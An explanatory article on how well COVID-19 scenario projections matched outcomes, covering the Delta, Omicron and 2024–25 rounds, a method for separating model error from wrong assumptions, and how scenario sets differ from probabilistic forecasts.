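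Rising trends were the hardest to project. When cases, hospitalisations or deaths were increasing, the median projection showed an increase 24% of the time and a decrease 23% of the time. It was roughly flat the rest of the time, partly because averaging projections that peak at different times flattens the peak.

The first two Delta rounds had the worst scores of any period, even though their two assumed levels for Delta's transmissibility bracketed most later estimates. Howerton and colleagues suggest that vaccine protection waned faster than expected and that people relaxed their precautions during the quiet early summer, neither of which the scenarios specified. In the Omicron rounds, early data from South Africa informed the assumptions, behaviour was fairly stable, and the projections beat the four-week forecasts for cases and hospitalisations.

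### A summer wave in none of the six scenarios

A later round covered April 2024 to April 2025. Its six scenarios combined three possible vaccine recommendations with two rates at which the virus escapes immunity, 20% and 50% a year. All six projected the main peak between December and mid-January. *Scenario Projections of COVID-19 Burden in the US, 2024-2025* (Loo, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger wave came in August and a smaller one in January. Loo, Jung and colleagues attribute the miss mainly to the assumption that the virus would escape immunity at a steady rate. Instead, a variant that escaped immunity well spread in the summer, and one that escaped it poorly spread in the winter.

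The 95% intervals for weekly deaths still contained close to 95% of outcomes, but they were wide. In the scenario with high immune escape and vaccines for everyone, the range for the year's deaths was 17,000 to 98,000.

Loo and colleagues argue that the value of the projections lies in comparing vaccine policies. Under high immune escape, they projected 814,000 hospitalisations if vaccines were recommended for everyone, with a range of 400,000 to 1.2 million. They estimated that this policy would prevent 104,000 hospitalisations compared with no recommendation, with a much narrower range of 55,000 to 153,000. An error that raises both scenarios equally cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. But nobody can observe the difference, and the projections may overstate it because they missed the summer wave. People infected in August already had some immunity when vaccination began in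 September.

### Separating wrong assumptions from a wrong model

When a projection misses, either the assumptions or the model could be at fault. Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, split the gap between projection and outcome into two parts:

M(s) − Y(a) = [M(s) − Y(s)] + [Y(s) − Y(a)],

where s is the assumed condition and a is the actual one, M is the model's projection, and Y is what happens in the real world. The first bracket is the model's error and the second is the effect of the wrong assumption. The difficulty is that nobody observes Y(s), the real outcome under the assumed condition.

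Suppose a model projects 10,000 hospitalisations if half the population is vaccinated. Only 40% are vaccinated, and 10,000 hospitalisations occur. If half had been vaccinated, there would have been only 8,000. The projection was 2,000 too high for the scenario it assumed, but it matched the observed count because the shortfall in vaccination added 2,000 hospitalisations.

Similarly, in *Annual Hospitalizations for COVID-19, Influenza, and Respiratory Syncytial Virus, United States, 2023–2024*, Bi, Bandekar and colleagues (2025) assumed nearly twice the actual uptake of COVID-19 boosters for the 2023–24 winter and did not foresee the variant JN.1. Their closest scenario still projected 1,029,000 hospitalisations for the three viruses together, compared with an actual total of 1,007,000. The projection for respiratory syncytial virus was 83,000 too low, and the total implies that the COVID-19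 projection was about 110,000 too high.

The Hub's evaluation tried to limit the problem by scoring only the scenarios closest to what happened. Howerton, who led the evaluation, now recommends that method only when no other is possible. Howerton and Lessler simulated outbreaks in 50 places, with scenarios of 30% and 50% vaccination and actual coverage in between, and found that the method gave biased estimates of the models' errors.

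Howerton and Lessler propose two alternatives that use differences between places. Evaluators can rerun each model with the coverage that each place actually reached, measure the errors, and estimate how they vary with coverage. Or they can use outcomes from places with different coverage to estimate what would have happened at 30% and 50% coverage. Rerunning the models recovered the distribution of errors in 14 of 20 comparisons, and estimating the missing outcomes did so in 10. They still prefer to estimate the missing outcomes in most cases, because rerunning old models requires modellers to ignore what they have since learned.

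The simulations assumed perfect data and models with nearly the right structure. Both alternatives also need an assumption that is measurable and varies from place to place. Vaccination coverage meets that condition, but a variant that reaches the whole country within weeks may not.

*Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) describes a test that gave the model the policies a government adopted in autumn 2020, but no later hospital data. From 13 starting dates, the model reproduced the wave's main turning points, including the downturn after a second national lockdown. At the longest horizon, it tended to exaggerate the fall in admissions. Because the test used the real policies, these errors come mostly from the model. However, the language model's training text may have described that wave, and success under the real policies does not show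 that the projections for other policies were right.

### Scenario sets and multi-phase forecasts

A scenario set and a multi-phase forecast can contain the same future phases. Suppose a city has 1,000 cases a day and will decide tomorrow whether to close its bars. The growth rate r would be −0.05 per day with closure and +0.05 per day without it. Ignoring reporting delays, the scenarios give 497 and 2,014 cases a day after two weeks.

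A forecaster also has to include the probability of closure. If it is 70%, the mean forecast is 952 cases. Neither decision would produce that number, so the forecaster has to report both possible outcomes and their probabilities. A hospital manager who has no say in the decision needs those probabilities to plan staffing. The mayor needs the separate case projections with and without closure to make the decision.

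A scenario specifies only whether and when the new phase begins, so the forecaster still needs a prior for how much closing the bars would lower the transmission rate β.

Readers cannot turn a set of scenarios into a forecast by averaging them. Equal weights would be right only if the scenarios were equally likely and covered every possibility, and all six scenarios for 2024–25 missed the summer wave. A forecaster using the same models would also have to assign some probability to outcomes that no scenario described, and decide how severe they might be.
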